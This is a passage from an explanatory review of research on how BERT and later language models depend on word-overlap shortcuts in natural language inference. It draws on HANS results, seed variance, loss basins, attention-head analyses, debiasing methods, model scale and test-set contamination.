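The problem also affects newer models and ordinary test sets, at least small ones. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared large language models fine-tuned with five random seeds. On RTE, another entailment task, the variance in accuracy was 18.2, a standard deviation of about four points. On QQP, a much larger set of question pairs, the variance was only 0.07.

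### Where the runs end up

A model's loss measures how wrong its predictions are on a set of examples. The loss surface is the loss as a function of all the model's parameters, like the height of a landscape at every point on a map. A basin is a region of low loss in which the straight line between any two models does not cross a ridge of higher loss.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used the same 100 models to check whether runs that behave differently on HANS lie in different basins. They took two models A and B, mixed their parameters in proportions that changed in steps of a tenth, and measured the loss of each mixture on 512 MNLI pairs. The height of the barrier between the models is

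barrier = largest value, over all proportions α, of loss(αA + (1 − α)B) − [α loss(A) + (1 − α) loss(B)]

If the barrier is zero, no mixture has a higher loss than the weighted average of the two models' losses. Juneja and colleagues then computed the convexity gap, their term for the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, for every pair of models and grouped the models by these gaps. They did not use HANS to form the groups.

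The models fell into two clusters, one of 12 that averaged 9.6 per cent on the non-entailed lexical overlap cases and one of 88 that averaged 30.1 per cent. Juneja and colleagues call the larger cluster syntax-aware and the smaller one syntax-unaware. "Syntax-aware" is generous, since models in the larger cluster still get most of these cases wrong. Juneja and colleagues base the label partly on the constituent cases, where these models tend to do worse than those in the smaller cluster. A model has to recognize a complete clause before it can wrongly assume that the clause follows, so they treat this failure as a sign of some syntactic knowledge.

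Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, the basin a model falls in explains a little under 30 per cent of the variance in lexical overlap accuracy. Most of the remaining variance is among the 88 models in the larger basin.

The two clusters also cast some doubt on the idea that all solutions fit MNLI equally well. The larger cluster averaged 84.4 per cent accuracy on MNLI and the smaller one 83.9. That difference is about 49 development pairs, many more than the seven or so complete counterexamples, so the larger cluster must also do slightly better on other MNLI pairs. Juneja and colleagues measured accuracy on the same validation set that they used for clustering, which may exaggerate the difference. They also found a curved path between a model from each cluster along which the loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant while the loss on HANS rose to a peak.

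More training might not improve the weaker runs. Juneja and colleagues followed models at three stages of fine-tuning on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions are duplicates. Models near the boundary between the two clusters tended to drift towards the larger one, but those near the centre of the smaller one became more firmly settled there. They conclude that basins can trap a run. This evidence comes from QQP rather than MNLI, and being trapped made little difference on QQP, where the two clusters scored 43.6 and 42.4 on a test of reordered questions.

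The split does not occur in all fine-tuning either. RoBERTa showed no clear clusters and did better on the lexical overlap cases. With BERT, training the classifier alone before the rest of the model removed most of the clustering, probably because every run then started the main stage of training from nearly the same point.

### Joining the layers of two runs

The loss surface describes whole models, so it cannot show which part of BERT differs between a good run and a bad one. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the difference by joining models. From the 100 runs, they took the ten that did best and the ten that did worst on the non-entailed lexical overlap cases. They then fed the output of one model's early layers into another model's later layers and measured the combined model's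 accuracy on MNLI. If the two models represent sentences the same way where they are joined, the combined model should work about as well as either one.

Joining two models at an early layer barely lowered accuracy, whichever groups the models came from. When more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first model, joining a good run to a bad one lowered accuracy considerably, while joining two good or two bad runs still had little effect. Brown and colleagues conclude that all the runs build similar features in their early layers and diverge only in the last ones.

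This fits the data-gap explanation well, since the early layers supply the same information to every run and the runs differ in how they use it. It does not establish that the shared information is grammatical, because the test measured only MNLI accuracy, and a model can score well on MNLI with little grammar. The comparison also covered only the 20 runs at the extremes, out of 100.

### The attention heads behind the two kinds of answer

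A model that answers some HANS cases correctly may have a syntactic mechanism that replaced the heuristic or one that works alongside it. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for these mechanisms among BERT's 144 attention heads, each of which determines how much information a word's representation takes from every other word.

They trained BERT on MNLI until well after its accuracy there had levelled off, because accuracy on HANS starts to rise later. Without any added counterexamples, their model got 86.7 per cent of the subject/object swaps right, more than any of the 100 runs.

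They then froze the model and searched for smaller sets of components that reproduce its predictions. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over the training data, and repeated the search with 12 random seeds for each size. With half the components removed, all the subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. On clauses under "if", their accuracy ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 per cent. One subnetwork got 41.4 per cent on swaps and 18.0 on clauses under "if", while another got 19.5 and 50.2. With 70 per cent of the components removed, the subnetworks still got 74 to 76 per cent on MNLI, but nearly all of them failed almost completely on HANS.

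Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence against one possible explanation, that BERT contains separate heuristic and syntactic subnetworks that compete during training. If it did, the subnetworks should share few heads, and the model should need fewer components when the syntactic one wins. Instead, nine heads occurred in every subnetwork, including those that failed on HANS, and the same nine were already present just before accuracy on HANS began to rise. As accuracy rose, the number of components needed to match the model on HANS increased sharply, while the number needed for MNLI stayed about the same.

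Four of the nine heads mostly connect words that occur in both sentences, as the lexical overlap heuristic requires. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core. They then removed heads from the full model, with the following effect on accuracy, in per cent.

| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject/object swap | Prepositional phrase | Clause under "if" | Clause under a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
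| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Three heads in layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing three of the nine core heads cut accuracy on swaps from 86.7 to 3.6 per cent but lowered MNLI accuracy by only 2.9 points. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes by adding heads that use the output of the core. The syntactic ability therefore neither replaced the heuristic nor works independently of it.

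The name "heuristic core" may be too strong. A model that lost its overlap heuristic should answer "entailment" less often, but without these three heads BERT answered "entailment" on 96 per cent of the swaps. The heads probably match words between the two sentences, which a model must do to compare who did what, and the tendency to answer "entailment" must come at least partly from other parts of the model. Removing the three heads is a bad way to fix the heuristic, whether or not this explanation is right.

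This is compatible with the layer-joining result. Three early heads matter most for the swaps, and the early layers are interchangeable between runs, so good and bad runs may share the same word matching but differ in which later heads build on it. Nobody seems to have tested this by pruning models from good and bad runs among the 100 and comparing them. Bhaskar and colleagues report similar results for RoBERTa and, with some differences, for GPT-2, but warn that models with seven billion parameters or more may work differently.

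### Shared syntactic heads in newer models

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, applied a more direct method, activation patching, to the Pythia and Gemma 3 language models. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two sentences that differ in one respect, copies the output of one component from one run into the other, and measures how the prediction changes. For example, "The man knows who the teacher liked" can end there, while "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object such as "her". If copying one attention head's output shifts the prediction from ending the sentence to adding an object, or the reverse, that head carries information about the missing object.

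They tested seven constructions with such a gap, including questions and relative clauses. In Pythia 1B, the same few attention heads in the middle layers mattered for these constructions. They found no common mechanism across eight constructions with words such as "any" and "ever", which need a negation or a similar context.

Shared heads make it more plausible that training on one construction could improve others, as Min and colleagues found with swaps. But amplifying the shared heads raised Gemma 3 1B's accuracy on HANS only from 52.3 to 54.9 per cent, little more than chance, so a model with a syntactic mechanism that works across constructions may not use it for inference.

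### The probing argument and its objection

Min and colleagues support the data-gap explanation partly with studies of what BERT represents before any NLI training. Many of these studies use probing, in which a researcher freezes the model and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a grammatical property from the model's internal representations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the representations contain information about that property.

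BERT does well on this and related measures. Probes can recover who did what to whom, and attention heads give similar evidence without a trained classifier. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), Kevin Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that single heads in BERT link verbs to their direct objects with over 75 per cent accuracy. The argument is that BERT could tell subjects from objects before it was fine-tuned on MNLI, so its failure when they are swapped would come from a gap in the training data.

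The standard objection to probing is that a model need not use the information that a probe detects. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on NLI. They trained models only on MNLI pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help predict the label. They then probed these models for tense and compared the results with those for models trained on the same number of ordinary MNLI pairs. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

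The probes did about equally well in both conditions. For one recurrent network, accuracy on tense was 82.9 per cent after ordinary training and 82.8 after training on past-tense pairs only, and accuracy on object number was 76.1 and 75.5. Much of the information the probes detected came from pretrained word vectors. When the network started with random vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent.

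One of their models adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, so it cannot represent which noun is the subject. A probe still predicted from it whether the subject was singular or plural with about 76 per cent accuracy, presumably because the nouns in a sentence often match in number. A probe can therefore be accurate even when the model represents no grammatical structure. *Pareto Probing* (2020) adds that a complex probe may learn the grammatical task itself. One safeguard is to measure selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on a control version of it.

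Ravichander and colleagues did not test BERT, and their main finding does not contradict the data-gap explanation, which holds that BERT has grammatical information but fails to use it. The objection applies more strongly to the further claim that a few examples will be enough to make BERT use it. A probe has a whole training set devoted to one property, while in fine-tuning that property has to prove useful among many others. The 100 runs all began with identical representations, so any probe of pretrained BERT would have given the same score for each, yet their accuracy on swaps ranged from zero to 66 per cent.

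Interventions such as patching and removing heads are better evidence of what a model uses, because they change its answers. The removal experiment shows that certain heads are necessary for the swaps, but not that they encode subjects and objects.

### When the pretraining varies too

All 100 BERT runs started from the same pretrained weights, and McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this on an artificial task. They pretrained 278 small Transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and varied only the initial weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In training, the four cities were either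 all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test mixed the two groups.

The final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each. The fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pretraining seed, except in models of middling quality. BERT might be one of these middling models on the swaps, which would explain why its fine-tuning runs vary so much, but no one has tested this. Model size may also matter. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger language models converge again late in pretraining, while those of smaller ones do not.

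A probe applied before fine-tuning was an informative but unreliable predictor of which models would generalize. The 10% of models with the best probe scores included 7 of the 15 that generalized best, but about three-quarters of that 10% did not generalize as well as those 7.

Yang and Park also created a clear case in which the pretrained model was the limit. They pretrained some models on data that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. Fine-tuning these models on exactly the missing relations did not raise any of 25 runs above the level of the poor models. Accuracy did rise when they trained such a model to imitate the internal representations of one whose pretraining had mixed the two groups of cities. Imitating only that model's predictions had little effect.

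The same kind of transfer worked in two small Pythia language models. In the smaller one, it raised accuracy on a test of two-step reasoning from 25.6 to 40.3 per cent. If pretraining left a comparable defect in BERT's representation of the passive, a few hundred extra passive examples might not repair it. This is only a possibility, because the city models are so simple.

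## Changing the training method or the model instead of the data

Accuracy on HANS can rise without added counterexamples if researchers change how BERT learns from MNLI or use a stronger model. When that happens, MNLI must already hold some signal that a different method or model can use. It contains 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, and 128 of these depend on sentence structure.

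### Letting a weak model absorb the shortcut

In ordinary fine-tuning, BERT can lower its training error quickly by learning that overlap means entailment. A product of experts removes most of that incentive. A much weaker model learns the shortcut first, and BERT then has to learn whatever the weak model cannot predict. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a weak model that sees only surface features of a pair, such as the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise.
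2. Freeze the weak model. For each training pair, multiply its probability for each label by BERT's probability for that label, and rescale the three products so that they add up to 1.
3. Measure the error of this combined prediction, and adjust only BERT to reduce it.
4. Discard the weak model and test BERT alone.

In symbols, for each of the three labels,

combined probability = (weak model's probability × BERT's probability) ÷ (sum of the same product over all three labels)

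MNLI's counts show why this helps. On each training pair, the push on BERT's score for "entailment" is the right answer (1 if the pair is entailed, 0 if not) minus the predicted probability of entailment. BERT initially gives each label a probability of about one third. A weak model that uses only the fact that a pair has complete overlap learns to give entailment a probability of 0.892, the share of such pairs that are entailed. The pushes on the 2,419 pairs with complete overlap add up as follows.

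| Training method | Towards "entailment", from 2,158 pairs | Away from it, from 261 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2,158 × 0.667 = 1,439 | 261 × 0.333 = 87 |
| Product of experts | 2,158 × 0.108 = 233 | 261 × 0.892 = 233 |

With the weak model in place, the two pushes cancel, so treating overlap as a sign of entailment doesn't reduce BERT's error. BERT can reduce its error on these pairs only by using some other feature that separates them. That feature doesn't have to be grammatical, since 133 of the counterexamples have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis.

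Learned-Mixin, a variant by Christopher Clark and colleagues, adds a factor that controls how much to rely on the weak model for each pair, and a penalty that keeps this factor from shrinking to zero.

### Training again on the hard examples

Another approach needs no list of shortcuts. Yadollah Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on MNLI and recorded the "forgettable" examples, which it either never got right or got right and later got wrong. They fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI, then continued training it on only the forgettable examples. A small network without pretraining relies mostly on shortcuts, so these examples should include many counterexamples to them. They should also include many labelling mistakes, which makes it less obvious that the method would work.

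A later method, Just Train Twice (JTT), is similar but uses the same kind of model in both rounds. It trains one model, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

### What these methods did for BERT

Min and colleagues compiled other groups' HANS results alongside their own. The table gives BERT's accuracy, with the result for their largest set of swaps in the last row.

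| Training | Entailed: lexical | Entailed: subseq. | Entailed: const. | Non-entailed: lexical | Non-entailed: subseq. | Non-entailed: const. | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Product of experts | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| DRiFt, a close relative | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
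| Learned-Mixin | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Retraining on forgettable examples | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MNLI plus 1,215 swaps | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.62 |

All four methods beat the swaps on HANS as a whole without adding any examples, but they differ in how often the model gets the entailed cases wrong. Averaged over the three heuristics, BERT wrongly rejected 2 per cent of the valid hypotheses after ordinary training, about 4 per cent with a product of experts, 22 per cent with Learned-Mixin and 25 per cent with DRiFt.

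Retraining on forgettable examples is the most informative comparison with the swaps because BERT wrongly rejected about the same share of valid hypotheses after each, 13 and 14 per cent. It correctly rejected 61 per cent of the invalid ones after retraining on forgettable examples, compared with 38 per cent after training with the swaps. Most of the difference comes from the subsequence and constituent cases, which the swapped sentences do little to illustrate. So BERT can learn something about those cases from MNLI, even though the corpus has only 72 pairs that contradict the subsequence heuristic and 58 that contradict the constituent heuristic.

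These figures are historical, and their ranking is not secure. Min and colleagues warn against comparing their method directly with the others, because they were studying how BERT responds when the data changes but the model and training procedure do not. Each figure also comes from a different group with its own training code. DRiFt and the product of experts train BERT on essentially the same combined prediction, yet BERT accepted 94 per cent of the valid lexical overlap hypotheses with one and 77 per cent with the other, so the weak model's features and the training details must matter a great deal.

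Another problem is that the baseline varies. In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers note that published HANS scores for ordinary fine-tuned BERT range from 50.0 to 62.5 per cent. Without changing the model's architecture, they got 54 per cent with the standard training code and 69 per cent, averaged over 16 runs, with their own. The second score is as good as Learned-Mixin's, so part of the apparent gain from a special method may come from the training setup.

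### The 2026 comparison

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) tests several of these methods with one codebase and one list of shortcuts. To find the shortcuts, GPT-4o read MNLI pairs without their labels and proposed surface patterns as short programs. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the patterns that were associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then reworded sentences to remove a pattern while preserving the right label, and the researchers checked whether the classifier became less confident in the label that the pattern suggests. By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten final patterns and RoBERTa on six. Both relied on all three patterns that measure overlap between the sentences.

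For the product of experts, the weak model's only input was which of these patterns a pair contained. The table shows the percentage of non-entailed HANS cases that each model got right, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation for lexical overlap.

| Model and training | Lexical | Subseq. | Const. | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 |
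| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| BERT, product of experts with balanced weights | 55.5 ± 18.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 | 65.0 |
| BERT, JTT | 34.2 ± 6.6 | 25.5 | 34.0 | 58.2 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4 ± 2.9 | 36.4 | 52.0 | 78.0 |
| RoBERTa, JTT | 74.3 ± 3.4 | 37.3 | 40.2 | 72.5 |

BERT's lexical overlap accuracy rose from about 10 to 54 per cent, a gain too large to be chance. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because the average of three runs that vary this much could easily be off by more than ten points. The result agrees well with the older one, which was 62, 19 and 30 per cent on the three heuristics.

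The baseline of 9.5 per cent is much lower than the 28 per cent average of 100 earlier runs. One reason may be that Ravuru and Srivastava used batches of 1,024 examples, so five passes through MNLI gave BERT fewer than 2,000 updates. BERT relies heavily on overlap when it is trained only briefly, so some of the 45-point gain may make up for the short training.

They state that every method except LEACE kept accuracy on the entailed cases above 97 per cent. But their averages imply lower figures for BERT, about 95 per cent with the product of experts and about 85 per cent with JTT. On RoBERTa, JTT did worse on HANS overall than ordinary training.

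When Ravuru and Srivastava froze a fine-tuned BERT and retrained only its final classifier on balanced data, the model did no better on HANS and lost 3.4 points on MNLI. So after ordinary fine-tuning, the representation that reaches the classifier does not separate the HANS cases well enough for a better classifier to help. The lower layers have to change too, and pretraining may have put the needed information in them.

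Replacing BERT with RoBERTa raised the HANS score by 22 points, nearly twice the gain from the best change of training method. RoBERTa did this while still relying on the overlap patterns, which shows that a model can use overlap as evidence and also override it.

### Changes that helped little

Several plausible changes failed. Bhargava and colleagues encoded the premise and hypothesis separately, so that BERT could not match their words directly, but the resulting models scored between 51 and 53 per cent on HANS. They also tried HEX, which removes from BERT's output whatever a simple word-based model captures. It scored 50.6 per cent on HANS and only 56 per cent on MNLI.

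Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into a pretrained model whose own parameters stay fixed, so they should protect the grammatical knowledge from pretraining if ordinary fine-tuning damages it. With the same training code, however, BERT-large scored 57 per cent on HANS with adapters and 72 with ordinary fine-tuning, and RoBERTa-base scored 57 and 73, so keeping pretrained knowledge intact does not ensure that a model uses it.

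Bhargava and colleagues also looked for a subset of MNLI from which a model could learn the task without the shortcut. They ranked the training pairs from easy to hard by a model's confidence in the right label during training, and trained first on easy pairs and then on growing numbers of hard ones. RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS with about a quarter of the training data, but lost its HANS accuracy when they added another 13 per cent. They found no such subset for BERT-base.

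Other groups built syntax into the model. In the compilation by Min and colleagues, a version of BERT with an extra layer designed to separate a word's role from its content scored 0.96 on the entailed lexical overlap cases and 0.70 on the non-entailed ones. Its average of 0.83 across the two labels is the highest in the compilation for this heuristic. But it scored only 0.04 on the non-entailed subsequence cases and 0.11 on the non-entailed constituent cases. A different model that received the output of a pretrained parser scored 0.07, 0.07 and 0.13 on the three non-entailed groups. Supplying grammatical structure did not help unless something in training led the model to use it.

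### Larger models and longer training

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, changed neither the data nor the objective. They fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS after one epoch and after six. Each figure is the median of six runs with different seeds and learning rates. The last column is calculated from their figures.

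| Model | Passes | MNLI | Entailed | Non-entailed | Two-label average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
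| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer training both reduce reliance on overlap. They measure reliance as accuracy on the entailed cases minus accuracy on the non-entailed ones, so lower is better. Longer training reduced BERT-base's score from 93.7 to 18.5, but a model that guessed at random would score about zero. BERT-base gained 40 points on the non-entailed cases and lost 35 on the entailed ones, so it relied less on the heuristic but barely improved at judging the sentences, with its average accuracy across the two labels rising by only about two points.

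The conclusion holds for the other three models. RoBERTa-base is the clearest case. Five more passes raised its accuracy on the non-entailed cases by 67 points and lowered its accuracy on the entailed cases by 1.4 points. MNLI accuracy barely reflected this change, rising by 1.2 points over the same period.

Model size in the ordinary sense explains only part of this. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned ten models and scored them on all of HANS, averaging over the two labels. These are their results with their own training code.

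| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 76.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 78.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 84.2 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 85.5 | 70.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.0 | 82.1 |

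The four smallest BERT models all stay at chance. ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, reaches 69 per cent with fewer parameters than BERT-small. RoBERTa-base matches BERT-large with about a third of the parameters. Something other than size must explain RoBERTa-base's advantage over BERT-base, and the amount of pretraining is a likely explanation.

Bandel and colleagues also attributed the advantage of large models to pretraining, though on weaker evidence. They grouped 3,000 unseen sentences by the probability an ensemble of language models assigned them, and compared how well the base and large models predicted words in each group. The large models were 4 to 8 per cent better on probable sentences and 15 to 33 per cent better on improbable ones. The researchers suggest that a model which handles rare text well in pretraining also learns more from rare examples in fine-tuning.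 The results fit this idea, but they are a correlation across two pairs of models.

The improvement does not carry over equally to other tasks. When trained to detect paraphrases and tested on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, RoBERTa-large got only 24 per cent of the non-paraphrases right after six passes through the training data, two percentage points more than RoBERTa-base.

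### Subsequence and constituent cases

Bandel and colleagues did not study the subsequence and constituent heuristics, and Bhargava and colleagues give only overall scores for ordinary fine-tuning. The breakdown in *UNMASK* shows that both heuristics improve too, but lag far behind lexical overlap. Moving from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base raised non-entailed accuracy by 71 points on lexical overlap, 29 on subsequence and 35 on constituent.

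The same lag probably persists in RoBERTa-large. With an overall score of 82 per cent and about 99 per cent on the entailed cases, it would get about 65 per cent of the non-entailed ones right. If it got 92 per cent of the non-entailed lexical overlap cases right, as in the experiment of Bandel and colleagues, it would average only about 51 per cent on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent cases. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different training code. A score near the top on lexical overlap alone therefore does not show that a model has mastered HANS.

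These remaining failures could come from missing counterexamples, since MNLI has fewer for the two narrower heuristics. They could also come from harder material, such as sentences that are easy to misparse and words like "probably" and "unless" whose meaning decides the label.

### What longer training learns from

The benefit of longer fine-tuning on the same corpus is compatible with the data-gap explanation because MNLI contains some evidence about overlap. According to *Generalization in NLI*, Lifu Tu and colleagues showed in 2020 that this benefit comes from the few HANS-like examples in MNLI, which take longer to learn than the rest. Without those examples, longer fine-tuning did not help.

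This is the best evidence on how to reconcile the two sets of experiments. Larger models and models trained for longer still need counterexamples, but fewer of them. A few hundred swaps and a few more passes through MNLI may then work in much the same way, by giving more weight to examples that BERT would otherwise neglect. This would also explain why the best objectives reweight the rare cases, and why the data gap is as much about how little weight some examples get as about which examples are missing.

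The signal in MNLI is narrow, however. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) takes models fine-tuned on MNLI and tests them on two sets of non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. The models got 93.6 per cent right on pairs from MNLI's development set and 56.2 per cent on pairs from HANS. So they had learned to handle the kinds of overlapping pairs that MNLI contains. Passives and adverbs such as "probably" are rare in MNLI, and the drop on HANS may partly reflect unfamiliar constructions rather than reliance on overlap. The comparison also has a weakness. It counts a pair as overlapping when more than 80 per cent of the hypothesis words occur in the premise, so a single word missing from the premise, such as "not", can be enough to reveal the label.

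Models that score better on HANS can still favour "entailment". Bhargava and colleagues took the MNLI training pairs on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base were least confident and inserted, deleted or swapped characters in 30 per cent of the content words. This makes the text harder to read and reduces the visible overlap between premise and hypothesis, which should, if anything, have made the models predict entailment less often. Instead, accuracy on entailed pairs rose by 12 to 36 points and accuracy on contradictions fell by 8 to 29. When these models are unsure, they tend to predict "entailment", even though MNLI's labels are balanced.

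### Models with billions of parameters

The evidence that models hundreds of times larger than BERT have no trouble with HANS is limited and mixed, so size and pretraining may not be all that matters.

Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on MNLI. They fine-tuned a second copy to write MNLI-like pairs, and it produced about 1.8 million. They then continued training the first copy on up to 73,080 of these pairs. They expected accuracy to rise on MNLI and fall on HANS, because a generator might exaggerate the patterns in its training corpus.

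That pattern appeared clearly for only one of the six starting models, the one trained on 20,000 MNLI examples. The model trained on all of MNLI also lost a fair amount on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the size of the synthetic set. Further training on original MNLI data generally improved HANS performance more, or reduced it less, than training on synthetic data.

The effect may have been weak because overlap predicted entailment about as well in the synthetic pairs as in MNLI. Complete overlap was about twice as common in the synthetic pairs, but among both the entailed and the non-entailed ones, so 92 per cent of overlapping pairs supported the heuristic, against 90 per cent in MNLI. The synthetic data also had about twice as many counterexamples per thousand pairs, although some of these may be mislabelled, since Zhang and Pavlick did not filter them.

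For their control experiment, they selected synthetic pairs so that every entailed pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. After training on these, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap cases fell towards zero. A model with more than 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base still adopts the heuristic when overlap consistently predicts entailment in the training data.

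*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* reports that the 530-billion-parameter model, without fine-tuning, scored only slightly above chance when the prompt contained no solved examples, and attributes this to biases in the model. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised its accuracy, so size alone was not enough to do well on the task in 2022.

Prompting can also cause the opposite error, in which a model rejects valid hypotheses. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), language models saw up to eight solved MNLI examples and then had to say whether a HANS hypothesis was "definitely true". Without intermediate reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 81 per cent of the valid lexical overlap hypotheses, 69 per cent of the subsequence ones and 96 per cent of the constituent ones. When the prompt asked it to reason in words first, it accepted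 16, 3 and 6 per cent. With the same prompt, GPT-4 accepted at least 96 per cent of each type. A researcher who looked only at the non-entailed cases could have mistaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's rejection of most hypotheses for an improvement.

The strongest published HANS result among large commercial models from 2025 is probably the 0.82 that Min, Yang and Wein report for GPT-4o. Small recent models do much worse. Gemma 3 1B scores close to chance, and fine-tuned OLMo2 models score around 60 per cent. Comparable scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. Separate scores for the two labels and the three heuristics would be most useful, because an overall 0.82 could combine perfect accuracy on lexical overlap with near-failure on some subsequence constructions.

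### Overlap inside current models

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, instead measured how models represent sentences internally. They tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with models trained specifically to represent sentence meaning, including one from the Qwen3 family. Each test item consisted of an original sentence, a paraphrase with different words, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but means something else.

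At every layer, they turned each sentence into a single vector and counted a success if

distance(original, paraphrase) < the smaller of distance(original, distractor) and distance(paraphrase, distractor)

Failures caused by shared words occurred throughout the models' layers but were less common in the upper ones. Instruction tuning mainly improved those upper layers. The specialised models were almost perfect when the distractor differed from the original in a name. They still struggled when it changed an attribute or a relation, including who does what to whom, which HANS's subject/object swaps test.

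This makes it unlikely that newer models have stopped encoding overlap. It does not show that they would fail on HANS, because Rizwan and colleagues did not test inference. Two sentences can be close together in a model's internal space while the model still has enough information to tell that one does not follow from the other. RoBERTa, for example, relies on overlap but still rejects most of HANS's invalid lexical overlap hypotheses.

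### A test set in public since 2019

BERT was released in 2018, before HANS was published, so its pretraining data cannot have included HANS. The pretraining data of any model trained on web text from 2019 onwards could include it, because the full set is public, McCoy and colleagues print its templates with their labels, and dozens of later papers repeat the examples. *Lost in Inference* (2024), which re-examines NLI datasets for large language models, also describes how HANS is built.

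A model with a high score may therefore have memorised particular pairs or learned the recipe for building them, for instance that a hypothesis with exactly the words of an active premise is never entailed. It may also have learned from explanations of the overlap heuristic, which would be a real improvement in its knowledge but not evidence that it found the rule in ordinary text.

Knowledge of HANS also influences the training methods. Researchers who gave a weak model the share of overlapping words already knew which shortcuts HANS tests, so their choice of features carried information about the test even though BERT saw no HANS-like examples. Ravuru and Srivastava try to avoid this by having a language model, GPT-4o, discover the shortcuts, and write that their pipeline "independently rediscovers" the known biases. But GPT-4o's training data probably included text about those biases,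 so that independence is doubtful. Retraining on forgettable examples is less open to this objection because it uses no list of shortcuts.

Models can still score poorly on HANS even though it is on the web, as Gemma 3 1B's near-chance result shows. But larger models memorise more, so the risk that memorisation inflates scores is greatest for the models that score highest. The newer look-alike constructions that Mackintosh and colleagues published in 2025 offer a partial check. GPT-4o got about 65 per cent of them right, compared with 82 per cent on HANS. However, the two sets test different constructions, and guessing would score lower on the newer one because it has three labels instead of two.

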